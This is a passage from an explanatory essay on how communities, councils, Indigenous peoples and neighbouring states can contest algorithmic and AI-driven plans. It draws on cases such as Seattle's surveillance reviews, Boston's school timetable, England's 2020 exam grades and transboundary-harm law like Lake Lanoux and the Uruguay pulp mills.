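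The causal evidence is better for workers on company boards. In 1994 Germany abolished the requirement for worker representatives on the boards of certain new companies but kept it for older ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared the two groups in a 2021 paper and found that companies with worker representatives invested more in equipment and buildings. This counts against the fear that giving workers a say reduces investment. However, workers held only a third of the seats, so the other board members could always outvote them.

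Unions that rely on bargaining power have a more mixed record. In a 2003 survey of the research, Menezes-Filho and Van Reenen found that unions tended to reduce spending on research and development in North American studies, but generally not in European ones. One explanation for the reduction is that a company has less reason to invest if a union can later claim much of the profit. How unions bargain, which differs between countries, may matter more than how strong the unions are.

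Nobody has yet measured whether the French suspensions improved the AI tools or only delayed them. The Gisi trial issues could provide some evidence, since they should show how much of a sub-editor's job the AI can do. The International Transport Forum, an OECD-linked body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If that still holds, the dockworkers' ban costs shippers little. It would cost them more if AI made automated cranes much better before the contract ends in 2030.

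## What local communities can stop

The farmers below the dams do not work for the company, so they have no works council or union contract. As residents, they may have some power through a local council that votes on purchases, permits or public services. Indigenous peoples have separate rights over projects on their land. People without any such power can still protest, and in Boston and England it took protesters only weeks to end plans that algorithms had produced.

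### Council votes on police surveillance

More than 20 American cities and counties have laws that give the elected council a say over police surveillance technology. Campaigners began promoting these laws in 2016. The police must usually write an impact report and a policy for using the technology. Residents then comment, an advisory body makes recommendations in some cities, and the council votes. San Diego must also consider each district where the equipment would go, according to a city document.

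Much of this equipment relies on AI. Automated plate readers, for example, photograph passing cars and turn the number plates into text that police can search.

| City | What the city changed or stopped | What went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | Banned facial recognition, limited the use of plate-reader data and dropped a gunshot detector | About 30 technologies, including new street cameras |
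| Oakland | Banned predictive policing and biometric surveillance | Nearly 300 plate-reading cameras, approved in 2025 |
| San Francisco | Banned facial recognition | Continued use of 31 older technologies without approved policies |
| San Diego | Voted to end its plate-reader contract in November 2026 | The same contract, which the council had voted to keep five months earlier |

Outright refusals are rare. Southerland's *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance* found that Seattle had not rejected any of the technologies it had reviewed by September 2021. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* shows that the council also approved every later group. The gunshot detector never reached a council vote, because the mayor dropped it in May 2024.

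The law may be stronger than this record makes it look, since departments might not ask for equipment they expect the council to refuse. The register also includes harmless items, such as a spotting scope for reading electricity meters. But Southerland points out that cities have mostly reviewed technology the police already had, and a council may find it easier to approve such technology than to take it away.

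Objectors often win only small changes. In 2019 Seattle's advisory group asked the city to restrict plate-reader data to criminal investigations and to keep it for 45 days instead of 90. The final policy included the restriction but kept the 90 days. A security researcher quoted in South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) said that on another occasion the city's technology chief sent the council none of the group's recommendations. The council can disregard the group without giving a reason.

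The council also depends on the police to describe their own equipment honestly. Bick (2024) recounts an investigation which found that Seattle police had left their detailed surveillance of the 2020 protests out of an impact report. A police sergeant had warned in an internal email that the report was "not accurate", but the council approved it.

Public opposition can have little effect when a council wants a technology, as with Seattle's street cameras. The council approved a pilot in October 2024 and expanded it less than a year later. PubliCola reported that it rejected amendments that would have limited the expansion or required a fuller evaluation. Councillor Bob Kettle disputed that opposition was overwhelming, saying that all 24 people he had just spoken to liked the idea.

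A new mayor, Katie Wilson, then paused much of the expansion. In November 2026, Wilson let it proceed, subject to some requirements from an outside civil-rights audit (Barnett, 2026, *Wilson Says Expanding Police Surveillance System Will Help Make Seattle*). Civil rights groups said this betrayed Wilson's campaign promises (Sundberg, 2026, *Wilson Greenlights Expansion of Surveillance in Seattle*).

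While reviewing a crime analysis tool in 2020, Oakland's privacy commission discovered that the tool could also predict crime. The commission proposed banning predictive policing and biometric surveillance, and the city council agreed in January 2021. The commission also opposed a $75,000 grant for cameras in Chinatown that would share footage with the police. The city withdrew the proposal and spent the money on street lighting.

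The commission had less success with plate readers. It examined the cases in which Oakland police had used them and found only one where they had been instrumental in solving a crime. In 2021 it recommended a two-year ban, partly because the police had not done the legally required audits. But in December 2025 the council voted 7 to 1 for a $2.25 million contract covering nearly 300 cameras. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) reports that the city had not signed it as of August 2026.

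In San Francisco, delay has helped the police. City departments were supposed to submit policies for their existing surveillance technology by the end of 2019. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that 31 technologies still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. Voters loosened the law in March 2024, so police can now use a new technology for up to a year before proposing a policy.

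The auditors also thought the city wasted effort by reviewing everything the same way. In nearby San Jose, only high-risk uses need a council vote. This seems a better use of a council's time, provided that the police don't decide for themselves what is high-risk.

San Diego's council adopted an oversight law after a dispute over cameras in streetlights, then exempted some security cameras and a police database from its advisory board's review, according to Courthouse News. On 16 November 2026 it voted 7 to 0 to end its plate-reader contract with Flock. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) calls this a "stunning turnaround". The mayor could still veto such a decision, as Bowen explained in October in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock* (2026).

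When a council must vote on a plan, opponents have a date to work towards, a document to criticise and politicians to hold responsible. This helps them, but the power to stop the plan still belongs to the council.

### The consent of Indigenous peoples

International law comes closer to giving the affected people themselves the power to refuse. Free, prior and informed consent means an Indigenous people agrees without pressure, before the decision, and knowing what the project involves. The right belongs to the people as a group, acting through its own institutions.

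The International Labour Organization's Convention 169, from 1989, binds only the countries that have ratified it, 24 at the last count. It requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". A government that wants to relocate them must normally get their consent, but may go ahead without it after following a procedure set out in national law.

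The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples goes further, but it does not bind states as a treaty would. Article 32 says states must consult Indigenous peoples "in order to obtain their free and informed consent" before approving projects that affect their land or resources, including water. Article 10 is stricter and forbids relocating them without their consent.

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, partly because they feared it would give one group a veto over national laws and projects. All four later endorsed it. In 2010 the US government said it understood the declaration to require meaningful consultation, but not necessarily agreement.

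The wording gives this view some support, because the drafters wrote a flat prohibition for relocation and could have written one for dams and mines. But if a people cannot refuse a project, the government has little reason to offer them better terms, and any agreement they give is not really consent.

In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, denied that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples created a general veto. But he argued that the more a project would harm a community, the more it needs that community's consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had similarly held in 2007 that Suriname had to get the Saramaka people's consent, not just consult them, for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

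Canadian courts enforce a constitutional duty to consult. In 2017 the Supreme Court cancelled permission for seismic testing near the Inuit community of Clyde River. The companies had answered residents' questions with a document of nearly 4,000 pages that was mostly not in Inuktitut and was hard to download over the slow local internet. Later that year the same court allowed a ski resort on land sacred to the Ktunaxa people, because the constitution guaranteed them a process, not a particular result.

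National law can give local communities something close to a veto. In Australia's Northern Territory, the traditional owners of Aboriginal land can refuse a company permission to explore for minerals, which usually keeps it away for five years, although the federal government can override them in the national interest. The owners must decide at the exploration stage, because they get no second veto when the company wants to start mining.

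An Indigenous people that fished the river below the dams could argue that the government needed its consent before approving the new release schedule. The farmers could not make this argument, even if they lost more, because the right to consent rests on a people's claim to govern itself and its territory.

### A community veto over criminal justice algorithms

*To Democratize Algorithms*, a 2023 article by Ngozi Okidegbe, proposes a similar power for communities that have no territory of their own. Okidegbe wants to shift power to the communities that policing and imprisonment affect most. They could refuse algorithms such as those that estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Courts may use these estimates to help decide who stays in jail before trial.

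Southerland concludes that Seattle's advisory group and three similar bodies lack power, partly because the police can break the rules with little consequence. A veto would give such bodies power and get them better answers. For instance, a board could reject a risk score until the court showed how often the score was wrong about people from each neighbourhood.

As in Amsterdam, a veto would leave the existing human process in place. Judges would still decide whom to detain, perhaps with worse biases that nobody had measured. Victims of crime also have a stake, and many live in the same heavily policed neighbourhoods. A board would therefore need the power to question current practice too.

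It would also need staff. Seattle's impact reports on plate readers ran to more than 300 pages each, and unpaid volunteers had to check them. One member told Southerland that without the expertise of the representative from the American Civil Liberties Union, the group would have been little more than a "rubber stamp". Berkeley has since given its police oversight body the power to demand records and summon police staff, which would be useful even without a veto.

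### Boston's school timetable

In December 2017, Boston's schools announced new start times for the following autumn, and parents had no veto. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built the algorithm behind the timetable. It would have changed start times at about 85% of the schools, in some cases by more than an hour.

School start times affect the cost of buses, and Boston was spending more than $100 million a year on school transport. One bus can serve a school that starts at 7:30 and another that starts at 8:30, but it cannot serve two distant schools that both start at 8:00. The researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, described the method in a 2019 paper. In simplified form, the algorithm looks for the timetable with the lowest value of

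Σ a(s,t) x(s,t) + Σ b(s,t,s′,t′) x(s,t) x(s′,t′)

Here x(s,t) is 1 if school s starts at time t, and 0 otherwise. The penalty a(s,t) is high when time t is bad for school s, for example because teenagers would have to get up too early. The second sum covers pairs of schools, and b is the transport cost of giving them those two times. Someone has to decide how large a should be compared with b, which amounts to deciding how much the city should pay for an extra hour of teenage sleep.

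The district wanted later starts for teenagers, earlier finishes for young children and lower costs. By its own figures, the plan would have raised the share of secondary pupils starting at 8:00 or later from 27% to 94%, and reduced the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%.

To make this possible, many younger children would have had to start school at around 7:15 or 7:30. Their parents would have had to find childcare from early afternoon, which is hardest for people with low pay and fixed shifts. The district had surveyed families about start times in general, but most parents learned their own school's new time only when the district published the full list.

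Parents filled public meetings, and thousands signed petitions. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, dropped the timetable about two weeks after publishing it. The district kept the old times, so most teenagers still started school before 8:00.

Joi Ito, who then directed the MIT Media Lab, wrote that the old timetable had favoured wealthier, whiter families, and that these families were prominent among the protesters. The new timetable would have shared the inconvenient times more evenly. A 7:15 start is still a real burden on a six-year-old, whatever the family earns, so the protesters weren't necessarily wrong. But the officials heard much more from people who were about to lose something than from the teenagers and families who would have gained.

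The researchers could have produced several timetables quickly, so the district might have let parents compare them before it chose one. Parents would still have disagreed, but they could have argued about how much to spend on buses instead of only rejecting the district's timetable.

### England's exam grades

In 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide most university places in England, because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, feared that the predictions were too generous, so it used an algorithm to keep national results close to those of earlier years.

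For a large class, the algorithm calculated a set of grades from the school's past results, adjusted for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. It then assigned those grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils. A brilliant pupil at a school that had never earned a top grade could therefore struggle to get one. In classes of five or fewer, where past results were a poor guide, the algorithm used the teachers' predictions instead. This helped private schools, which have more small classes. Their share of A grades or better rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive state schools.

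The algorithm lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had predicted. Pupils protested in the streets and lawyers threatened to sue. Four days after the results came out, the government let pupils keep their teachers' prediction if it was higher. Universities then had to find room for many more students than they had planned.

This time the protests mainly helped the pupils whom the plan had treated worst. They were unusually well placed to win because each had written proof of the loss, they lived in every constituency, and the government already had another set of grades it could use.

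### What 43 disputes have in common

The dispute over exam grades is one of 43 in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study by Yulu Pi and colleagues. They searched an online database of AI incidents, two earlier studies and the news, and found 87 possible cases. They kept those in which someone made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation, and stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new. One researcher classified every case and two others each checked half. They disagreed about 12 cases, which they settled by gathering more evidence.

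The people who objected were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers and their organisations, and regulators. Even regulators can lack power. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, has largely avoided paying European fines because it has no office or assets in the EU.

Organisations tended to resist in six ways.

| Response | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity |
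| Deny or play down the harm | Arkansas stressed that some disabled people had gained hours of home care, when nearly half had lost many |
| Limit who can object, or where | Clearview AI argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to a New York company |
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the exam results "robust" |
| Withhold information | A data centre developer made local officials sign secrecy agreements |
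| Delay, or concede a little | Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its care budget formula but had not finished by 2026 |

Five things seemed to influence the outcome: whether objectors could trace a clear harm to someone, whether they had allies and publicity, how much the organisation would lose by giving way, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how the objectors framed their case. Four disputes that ended within the year, including the one over exam grades, involved an obvious harm and an alternative the organisation could adopt with little loss. Objectors did worse when the harm had not happened yet and the organisation had a lot to lose. A campaign against facial recognition on São Paulo's metro faced both problems.

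The farmers would face these obstacles too, because they would be objecting to a forecast and the winter power is worth a lot to the company. The study suggests that people in this position should first collect evidence and press for procedural safeguards. The plaintiffs in the Idaho care budget case made progress this way, by relying on due process.

The researchers coded 16 of the 43 disputes as leading at least partly to an organisation abandoning a system or project, and six as producing nothing or only a symbolic response. These figures are a poor guide to an objector's usual chances. The researchers looked for well-documented disputes, and one of their sources was *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, so quiet complaints that went nowhere are probably missing. The five factors are plausible explanations, but the researchers did not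 test whether they predict the results of new disputes.

Victories can also be temporary. San Francisco banned facial recognition in 2019, but a lawsuit later accused the police of getting around it by having other people run the searches.

### Permits for data centres

Developers usually need permission to build data centres, so local opponents often have a formal approval to contest, which the Boston parents lacked. Residents worry about water, electricity bills and noise. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, though delayed projects made up most of that sum.

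In Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, the developer's secrecy agreements stopped elected officials from telling residents about the project. Residents campaigned against it anyway, and it collapsed the same year. A council can block a project by refusing a permit, but residents need to learn about the plan before the council approves it if they are to influence that decision.

By 2026 the disputes had reached Congress, where some members proposed a national pause on certain new data centres. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026) reports that many communities still feel consulted but not heard. It recommends community benefit agreements, which are binding contracts in which a developer promises, for example, to protect the water supply or hire local people. But it concedes that a community needs bargaining power to get a good agreement. A poor county that needs the tax revenue may settle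 for much less than a rich suburb that would be happy to see the developer leave.

A town's permit power also ends at its border, so a company that is refused a permit for a data centre may build it a few miles away and draw on the same river. Permits give a town even less control over the dam company, which needs no building permit to change when it opens its gates.

### Whether local power reaches the people most affected

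Critics say that local vetoes give more power to people who already have it, and some good evidence supports this. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. They found that people who spoke about new housing were more likely than other voters to be older, male and homeowners. About 63% of the speakers opposed the projects and 15% supported them. Most of the people who might have moved into the new homes did not live there yet, so they had little chance to speak.

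In *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026) argue that public hearings often reward the loudest voices or come too late. They prefer citizens' assemblies, which would help include people who never attend a hearing.

Seattle's own review found that comments on surveillance came mainly from white people in neighbourhoods that were not heavily surveilled, though the numbers are less clear. On average, Black people made up 11% of commenters and 7% of the population, while Hispanic people made up 1% of commenters and 7% of the population. An average of only nine people commented on each technology, so these percentages don't prove much, but the low number of commenters shows that the city reached hardly anyone.

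Taking power away from local people would not necessarily help those most affected either. Seattle's elected council extended cameras to the Central District, a historically Black neighbourhood, despite objections from civil rights groups. Some residents may want cameras because they fear gun violence, while others may fear the police more. Neither a citywide vote nor a packed meeting settles which of them should decide.

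The criticism is strongest where stopping a plan preserves an arrangement that already suits the objectors, as in Boston. It applies less to Indigenous consent, which belongs to a defined people whether or not its members can attend meetings. The exam protests also show that a large group with little money can win, at least when everyone can see the harm on the same day.

Before voting, a council could reduce the bias by finding out who would gain and who would lose from the plan and from the status quo. For the dam plan, it would have to visit the small farms as well as the large ones with their own wells, and ask households what they pay for winter heating. This would still leave out the farmers across the border.

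## What other states can demand

The farmers across the border cannot vote against the government that regulates the dam company, but their own government can complain to that government. If the new release schedule would seriously harm the neighbouring country, international law entitles that country to information about the plan, time to respond and a hearing. It rarely entitles the country to block the plan.

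### The duty to take care

A state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm in another state. In the leading early case, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in western Canada, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and limited the smelter's emissions.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, set out the modern version of this duty in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). It says states must behave as a good government would, which means finding out which activities are dangerous, making adequate rules and checking that operators follow them. More dangerous activities call for more care, but states do not have to guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

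If a private company runs the activity, the state's job is to regulate it properly. In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough. The neighbour's complaint about the dams would likewise be against the government that let the company dry out the river.

The Commission counts harm as significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not "serious" or "substantial". Damage to agriculture counts. The duty covers activities that will probably cause significant harm and those that have a small chance of causing a disaster. But the harm must come from an activity's physical consequences. The Commission left out the effects of economic and monetary policy to keep the subject manageable, so a neighbouring state could complain about dry fields but not about a rise in electricity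 prices.

### From warning to consultation

The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) turn this duty into a procedure.

| Step | The state where the activity takes place | The state it may harm |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | Studies the possible harm abroad before approving the activity | Can ask for notice, with documented reasons, if it has heard nothing |
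| Notify | Sends a warning, the assessment and the technical information behind it | Can check the forecast |
| Wait | Approves nothing until it gets a reply, for up to six months | Can prepare its reply |
| Consult | Discusses how to prevent or reduce the harm, within an agreed time | Can propose changes |
| Decide | Takes the other state's interests into account | Keeps any other legal claims it has |

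The two states should look for a fair balance between their interests. They consider how valuable the activity is, what prevention would cost, who would pay, and whether the operator could do something else instead. They also consider what standards the complaining state applies to its own similar activities. A country that dries out its own downstream neighbours every spring would therefore have a weaker case against the dam company.

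If the state planning the activity thinks it owes no notice, it has to explain why. The other state can still demand consultations and ask it to suspend the activity "for a reasonable period" while they take place. If the two still disagree after six months and cannot agree on how to resolve the dispute, either can call for an impartial fact-finding commission. Both states must consider its findings in good faith but don't have to accept them.

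These articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). Parts of the procedure still bind states because they also appear in treaties or customary law, but the six-month wait generally binds only states that have agreed to a similar one.

The Espoo Convention, a binding treaty that applies mainly in Europe, requires its members to notify neighbouring states of certain projects, including large dams, no later than they tell their own public. People in the affected area abroad must have the same opportunity to comment as people at home. IAIA's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, a short guide from a professional association, adds that general international law requires an assessment even from states outside the convention.

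### Lake Lanoux and the pulp mills

In the 1950s France planned to send water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, down a drop of nearly 800 metres to generate electricity. The water normally flowed into the River Carol and on to Spain. France promised to return the same amount to the Carol before it reached the border. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty required its agreement before the works could go ahead, according to the case report, *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (Arbitral Tribunal, 1957).

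The tribunal ruled for France. Requiring prior agreement would give one state a veto over how another used its own territory, and the tribunal would not assume, without clear evidence, that France had accepted such a limit. France did have to consult Spain in good faith and take Spain's interests into account. Ending the talks without good reason or systematically refusing to consider Spain's proposals would have broken that duty.

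Spain also had a weak case on the facts. The International Water Law Project's *Other Tribunals* attributes Spain's defeat to France's promise not to change the volume of water. Unlike Spain, the neighbour could show harm, because the dam plan would change when the water arrives. The neighbour still would not have a veto, but it could argue that the schedule was unlawful.

A state that skips the consultation may lose very little. In the early 2000s two companies planned pulp mills on the Uruguayan bank of the River Uruguay, which forms the border with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to notify Argentina before approving them, but Uruguay approved them first. Maljean-Dubois and Richard recount in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* that the Spanish sponsors of one mill dropped it in September 2006. The other, Orion, began operating in 2007.

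Argentina had sued Uruguay in the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. In 2006 the court refused to stop construction of the mill while it considered the case. *Global Administrative Law* explains that Argentina wanted Uruguay to restore the site to its earlier state. Uruguay replied that Argentina had shown no harm that would justify dismantling the mill, and that dismantling it would eliminate jobs.

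In April 2010 the International Court of Justice (2010) found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. It also found that Uruguay had not broken its duties to protect the river from pollution. The court considered its declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), and the mill stayed open.

This was fair as far as the mill was concerned, because closing a plant that had caused no proven damage would have hurt its workers more than the officials who failed to send the notice. But it leaves a government that expects to win the argument about harm with little reason to consult. Argentina did win a useful ruling that general international law now requires an assessment before industrial activity that may cause significant harm across a border. The court also held that none of the texts Argentina relied on obliged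 Uruguay to consult the people living along the river.

### Hinkley Point C

In March 2013 Britain approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in south-west England. It had concluded that significant effects abroad were unlikely, so it did not formally notify its neighbours under the Espoo Convention.

An Taisce, an Irish conservation body, challenged the approval in the English courts. The judges heard the case but ruled in 2014 that the minister did not have to treat a severe accident as likely when the chance was so remote. The Commission's articles would have helped An Taisce more, because they cover a low probability of disaster.

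Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a member of the German parliament, instead complained to the compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, which gives environmental groups wide access to courts. The committee accepts complaints from individuals. Kotting-Uhl argued that Britain had discriminated against Germans by not letting them take part in the assessment. The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention* reports that the committee agreed, but describes the ruling as very unlikely to affect the project. The committee adopted its findings on 19 June 2017, according to a statement published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). Construction had already begun by then.

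The Energy Mix's *UN Tells UK to Consult EU Neighbours on Hinkley Site Impacts* (2017) reported in March that a UN committee had asked Britain to suspend the work. The Espoo members met in June but did not decide the case. EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) complained that this left no precedent for other countries to follow. In a letter to Germany the next month, the UK government (2017) noted that the meeting had not endorsed the Espoo committee's recommendations. It offered to share updated environmental information, and construction continued.

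People who objected to Hinkley gained almost nothing, but their complaints seem to have had more effect on later projects. When the Planning Inspectorate notified other countries of another large nuclear station, it wrote that it was "mindful of the findings" about Hinkley. This suggests that criticism can change how officials behave even when it carries no penalty.

Britain had been able to decide for itself whether anyone abroad needed to know. A state that wants to avoid a consultation can judge the risk too small to mention, and its neighbours may not discover the mistake until building has started.

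### Harm to no state in particular

Argentina could sue over the pulp mills because they stood on a river it shared. It is less clear which states can complain when the harm affects everyone. In 1966 the ICJ rejected a case that Ethiopia and Liberia brought over South Africa's rule in what is now Namibia, finding that neither had a legal right of its own at stake. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case.

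The court has since become much more generous about who may sue. In 2012 it let Belgium sue Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad. It reasoned that every party to the UN Convention against Torture has a legal interest in the others' compliance. In 2022 it let The Gambia, in West Africa, sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya. The Gambia did not have to show any special injury to itself.

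In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to the climate in an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly. It held that states must take stringent care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating companies. Since every state has an interest in the climate, any state can demand that another stop breaking this duty. A state that wants reparation for itself must show that it was injured and that there is a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the injury. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts take them seriously.

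This is much more open than the American rules on standing. The Gambia could bring its case without naming an injured Gambian, while the Sierra Club had to name a member whom the timber sales would harm. But the ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Fewer than half of UN members have done so in general terms, and the United States and China are not among them.

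In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's general jurisdiction, so the cases against the other six did not proceed. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued.

### The dam plan across the border

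The neighbouring country has a fairly good claim against the government that regulates the dams, because lost irrigation water is physical and easy to measure. The Commission's articles apply to new activities and to major changes in existing ones. Its examples of such changes include changes in production and the "large-scale employment of new technology". Adopting an AI planner might therefore count as a major change, but the neighbour would do better to rely on the loss of water.

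The upstream government may not know about the schedule, since the company might not need a permit for it. The Commission would require permission for such a change and expects governments to keep looking for new risks. The Espoo Convention covers a major change only if a public authority has to decide on it, so it might not cover the company's schedule. In 2014 the convention's members accepted that Ukraine should have assessed a plan to keep two old reactors running, even though it involved no new power station, but that plan needed approval from Ukraine's regulator.

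If no notice comes, the neighbouring state has to explain why it expects harm. A gauge on the river would show the change only after the farmers had begun to lose water. The planner's forecasts would be better evidence, and a proper notice should include them. The Commission lets a state withhold industrial secrets as long as it shares as much as it can. The company could plausibly keep its electricity price forecasts secret, but a table of its planned weekly water releases reveals much less.

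The date of the notice could matter more than its contents. If the neighbour received it on 1 December and took the full six months to reply, the upstream government could not approve the schedule before 1 June, and the farmers would have their water that spring. If the notice arrived on 1 June, the wait would end in December, and the company could still hold back the next spring's meltwater.

States elsewhere could not use the climate opinion to join the claim, because a river shared by two countries is not a common resource of the whole world. The farmers across the border cannot go to the ICJ either, since only states can bring cases there. Their government could give up the claim in return for cheap winter electricity or a trade deal that does not benefit the farmers.

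The foreign farmers may have a better chance in the courts of the company's home country. Under the Commission's articles, a state must not discriminate against victims because they live abroad or suffer the damage there. The foreign farmers could then sue on the same terms as the local ones. But if the local farmers have no case because the law allows the new schedule, equal treatment doesn't give the foreign farmers a case either.

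### What the AI agreements add

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. The journal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* states that the treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from the Council's member states. It is therefore not yet in force.

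Once the treaty applies, its parties will have to report to one another on how they carry it out, exchange information and try to settle disputes by negotiation. A state could use these procedures to complain that another party was failing to control a harmful AI system. But the treaty creates no duty to warn a neighbour about a particular system, no waiting period and no court. It also excludes national defence and does not oblige parties to cover national security.

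Each party to the treaty can choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the treaty's obligations to them, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The treaty protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so the neighbour's farmers would need to show that losing their water was a human rights matter.

The UN's work on AI includes more states but places fewer obligations on them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can take part. Both deal only with non-military AI. A small country could use the Dialogue to describe how AI systems built elsewhere are affecting it, but no state has to answer a complaint made there or delay a project in response.

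On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a more specific proposal, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes its four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should benefit the public while staying out of the hands of bad actors.

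Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The proposed duty to tell governments about risks comes closest to giving other states a right to notice. The announcement does not specify which governments developers would have to tell. If an American company had to inform only the US government, a country such as Nepal might not hear about a fault in a model its hospitals used. The proposal also applies to companies that develop powerful AI, so it probably would not cover a dam operator that used an ordinary planner to make a harmful plan.

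Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, stresses that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Britain is seeking international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could avoid conflicting rules, but if the talks fail or drag on, Britain could go for some time without an agreement or a law.

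### Should states have to announce risky AI projects?

Some lawyers think other states can already demand quite a lot. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. They rely on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact legal meaning, so a government that prefers not to regulate could dispute this obligation.

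The Commission's articles cover a small chance of a disaster, which supports part of their argument. The articles' requirement of a physical link is a bigger problem for it. A data centre that drained a shared river would clearly meet the requirement. A model that helped a criminal break into a foreign hospital's computers might not, since the harm would depend on what somebody chose to do with the model.

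States would have to do less under a duty to notify than under a duty to regulate. Suppose a company's tests showed that its new model could find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids. If the company's government had to tell other states before the release, those states could not stop the release, but they could repair their systems first. They might also know something the developer did not, such as how many of their hospitals still relied on the vulnerable software. The Commission likewise says that the state at risk from a physical hazard may know best which places are most exposed.

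Governments would object that such notices reveal secrets. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) considers this problem for a related duty on governments to notify legislatures about certain offensive military uses of AI. The notice would confirm only that an internal review took place and state whether it found the expected harm proportionate. That would protect the secret evidence, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust a conclusion it could not check. For civilian projects, it seems better to follow the Commission and share everything except what is truly sensitive.

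The same paper identifies a loophole that the Hinkley objectors would have recognised. If the duty begins only once a government finds a project risky, the government can avoid the duty by never making that finding. The paper therefore proposes tying the duty to the authorisation of a project. For civilian AI, states could agree on measurable triggers, such as the computing power a project uses or its results in a standard test.

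Sovereignty is a weaker objection, because a state that has to notify others still makes the decision, as France did at Lake Lanoux. The number of notices would be a more practical problem. Popular AI products affect people in nearly every country, and a foreign ministry that received a notice for each update would soon stop reading them, so the duty would need a high threshold.

Rivalry is much harder to deal with. A notice could reveal to a competitor what a country was building and how far it had got, and the country might not trust the competitor to send honest notices in return. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to break an agreement secretly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that finding a data centre does not show what it is used for. Methods that could check this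 without leaking secrets are at an early stage.

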